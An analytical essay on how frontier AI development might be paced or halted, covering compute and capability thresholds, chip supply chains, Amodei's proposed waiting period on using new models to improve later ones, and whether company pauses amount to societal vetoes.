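Laws already use the size of these runs to decide which models to regulate. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 calculations, and California and New York use 10^26. Today's largest runs may take about 10^27, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a politically conservative commentary. An Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022, can do perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second during training. A run of 10^27 would need about 320,000 of these chips for 90 days. With cooling, they would draw roughly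 450 megawatts, about half the output of a large nuclear reactor. Newer chips would reduce the number, but the project would still be easy to notice.

Large-scale computing therefore meets several of the conditions that make laboratories and DNA suppliers good places to enforce a veto. It is scarce and visible, and few companies control the supply. Nvidia designs most of the chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. Hot Air argues that Nvidia's position is eroding as companies find other chips, but TSMC makes many of those too.

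Computing is weaker on the condition of necessity, because the amount a developer needs keeps falling. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that better algorithms halved the computing required for a given level of language ability about every eight months. At that rate, work that takes 320,000 chips today would take 40,000 in two years, or 5,000 if AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress. A fixed cap would therefore eventually permit what it was meant to prevent, and lowering the cap to keep up would bring many more companies and universities under it. METR's finding that compute growth did not cause the recent acceleration also suggests that computing is weaker on this condition.

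Researchers can also learn a lot from small experiments before attempting a large run. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued during its delay, and that Amodei expected this research to recover some of the lost time. A limit on single runs would miss thousands of small ones. A limit on all the computing a company devotes to making models more capable would include them, but someone would have to decide which experiments counted. For example, an experiment that shows how a model reasons may help people both monitor the model and make it more capable.

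A secret project would be easier to hide if it needed fewer chips. An electricity company would notice 320,000 of them, but 5,000 could go unnoticed among other equipment in an ordinary data centre. A thief who copied a finished model's parameters would not need to train it, which is why Anthropic has moved sensitive work to restricted computers. Governments are trying to track chips. In late 2026 Congress was considering closer monitoring of Nvidia chips sold abroad, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. New American rules on remote access to chips have already led Nvidia to suspend shipments to Southeast Asia, Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports. Such controls also affect customers with no interest in building superintelligence.

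#### Thresholds based on ability

Amodei would rather have an agency block models that pass a certain level of ability but lack matching safeguards. This targets the danger more directly than a compute cap, but it needs a reliable way to measure ability. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

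OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A lower score is better. If a model always gave the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity would be 10. According to UA.News, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that companies calculate perplexity in different ways, which makes their scores hard to compare. Further training can also make a model much better at programming or hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

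Computing power is therefore most useful for finding the few projects that an agency should test. It is much less useful for deciding which of them are dangerous, and an agency that relies on it will find fewer projects as training becomes cheaper.

### Stop, slow down or carry on

People who want a halt think nobody knows where the danger begins. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and understood Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow to 50 km/h. After Amodei's second essay, he revised the proposed speed to 85 km/h (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, accepts that AI will save lives but thinks specialised models can do so without improving themselves (Ralston, 2026,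 *Stop!*). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

A halt would need enforcement. When Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called for a pause in frontier training, the entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, in *DealBook AGI panel*). His claim is too strong while frontier training needs enormous data centres, because inspectors could monitor those without monitoring everyone else. It becomes more plausible if the same training can ever be done on a few thousand chips.

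Amodei considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, since studying the weak models of the time would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He writes that today's models are an almost endless source of insight. But if so, researchers could learn from them for a long time without building stronger ones. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every country. Amodei should say yes if his main concern is China, and no if he thinks the benefits alone justify continuing.

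The waiting period is the most specific part of Amodei's plan. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, except for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Research would continue during the wait because people could still use the previous model. If the new model makes research s times as fast as the old one, a wait of T days delays progress by T(1 − 1/s) days. With a 90-day wait, a model that speeds up research by 20% would have its use delay progress by 15 days, and one that doubles the speed by 45. The delay therefore grows as AI does more of the research, which is sensible for a rule meant to slow such research.

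Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that a self-improving Claude would need six more generations to become extremely dangerous. If each generation doubled the speed of research, the 90-day rule would add about nine months in total, while Anthropic's 14-day rule would add six weeks. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a nine-month delay could use up most or all of that lead if China did not slow down too.

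Hot Air makes the main objection of people who reject limits because of competition: an American law would bind only American laboratories, and Chinese companies would not admit Western auditors. President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also rejected the call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The competition objection is serious against a long unilateral halt but weaker against a delay of a few weeks. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, instead disputes the danger and regards the recent security incidents mainly as engineering failures.

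Others fear whoever would hold the power to stop research. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, complained that Amodei had written pages about controlling AI and nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also thought that rules only large companies could afford to follow would protect those companies from competitors. A draft bill promoted by Anthropic, which leaked in October, would have overridden state laws, although Amodei's November essay says states should be free to go further. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of regulatory capture because companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, and this argument is happening in public, though the leaked draft suggests that some of it was also happening in private.

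### Whether a company's own pause is a societal veto

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped their own work, chose the conditions for resuming it, and could change those conditions without asking anyone, so their pauses were self-restraint rather than vetoes. The scientists of 1974 also restrained themselves, but they publicly asked everyone in their field to do the same, and most of the field depended on one funder. Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call in September, but Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

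Self-restraint can still be valuable. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and Anthropic gave up six weeks in a race where, by Amodei's account, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But outsiders can't easily tell a voluntary pause from an ordinary delay. One critic quoted by Hot Air suspected that Anthropic had missed its schedule and presented this as moral restraint. Nobody has shown that this happened, but Anthropic could choose how much evidence to release.

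Anthropic's 14-day rule is slightly different because, if an AI agent is doing the research, the company is restraining an investigator other than itself, much as an employer might forbid a project that an employee proposed. The company may be vetoing the agent's research, but society isn't, because the public has no more say in this rule than in any other company policy.

Another problem with letting companies judge their own limits is that outsiders can rarely check those judgments. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR could report this because it had unusual access. Embedded evaluators could make such checks routine, but Mowshowitz says they have not received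 the full employee-like access that the companies promised. Even with full access, an evaluator could report that a company had passed a threshold but could not make it stop.

The political scientist Dave Karpf asks whether the industry should set its own pace, given that Amodei's company is winning the race (Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). Both companies accept part of this criticism. Amodei says voluntary measures are not enough, because one company that ignored them could endanger everyone. The agency he proposes could order a company to stop and would answer to a legislature that voters can replace. OpenAI writes that how far AI should surpass people is a question "that society must answer", but it gives government no specific role and does not say what would happen to a company that ignored the answer.
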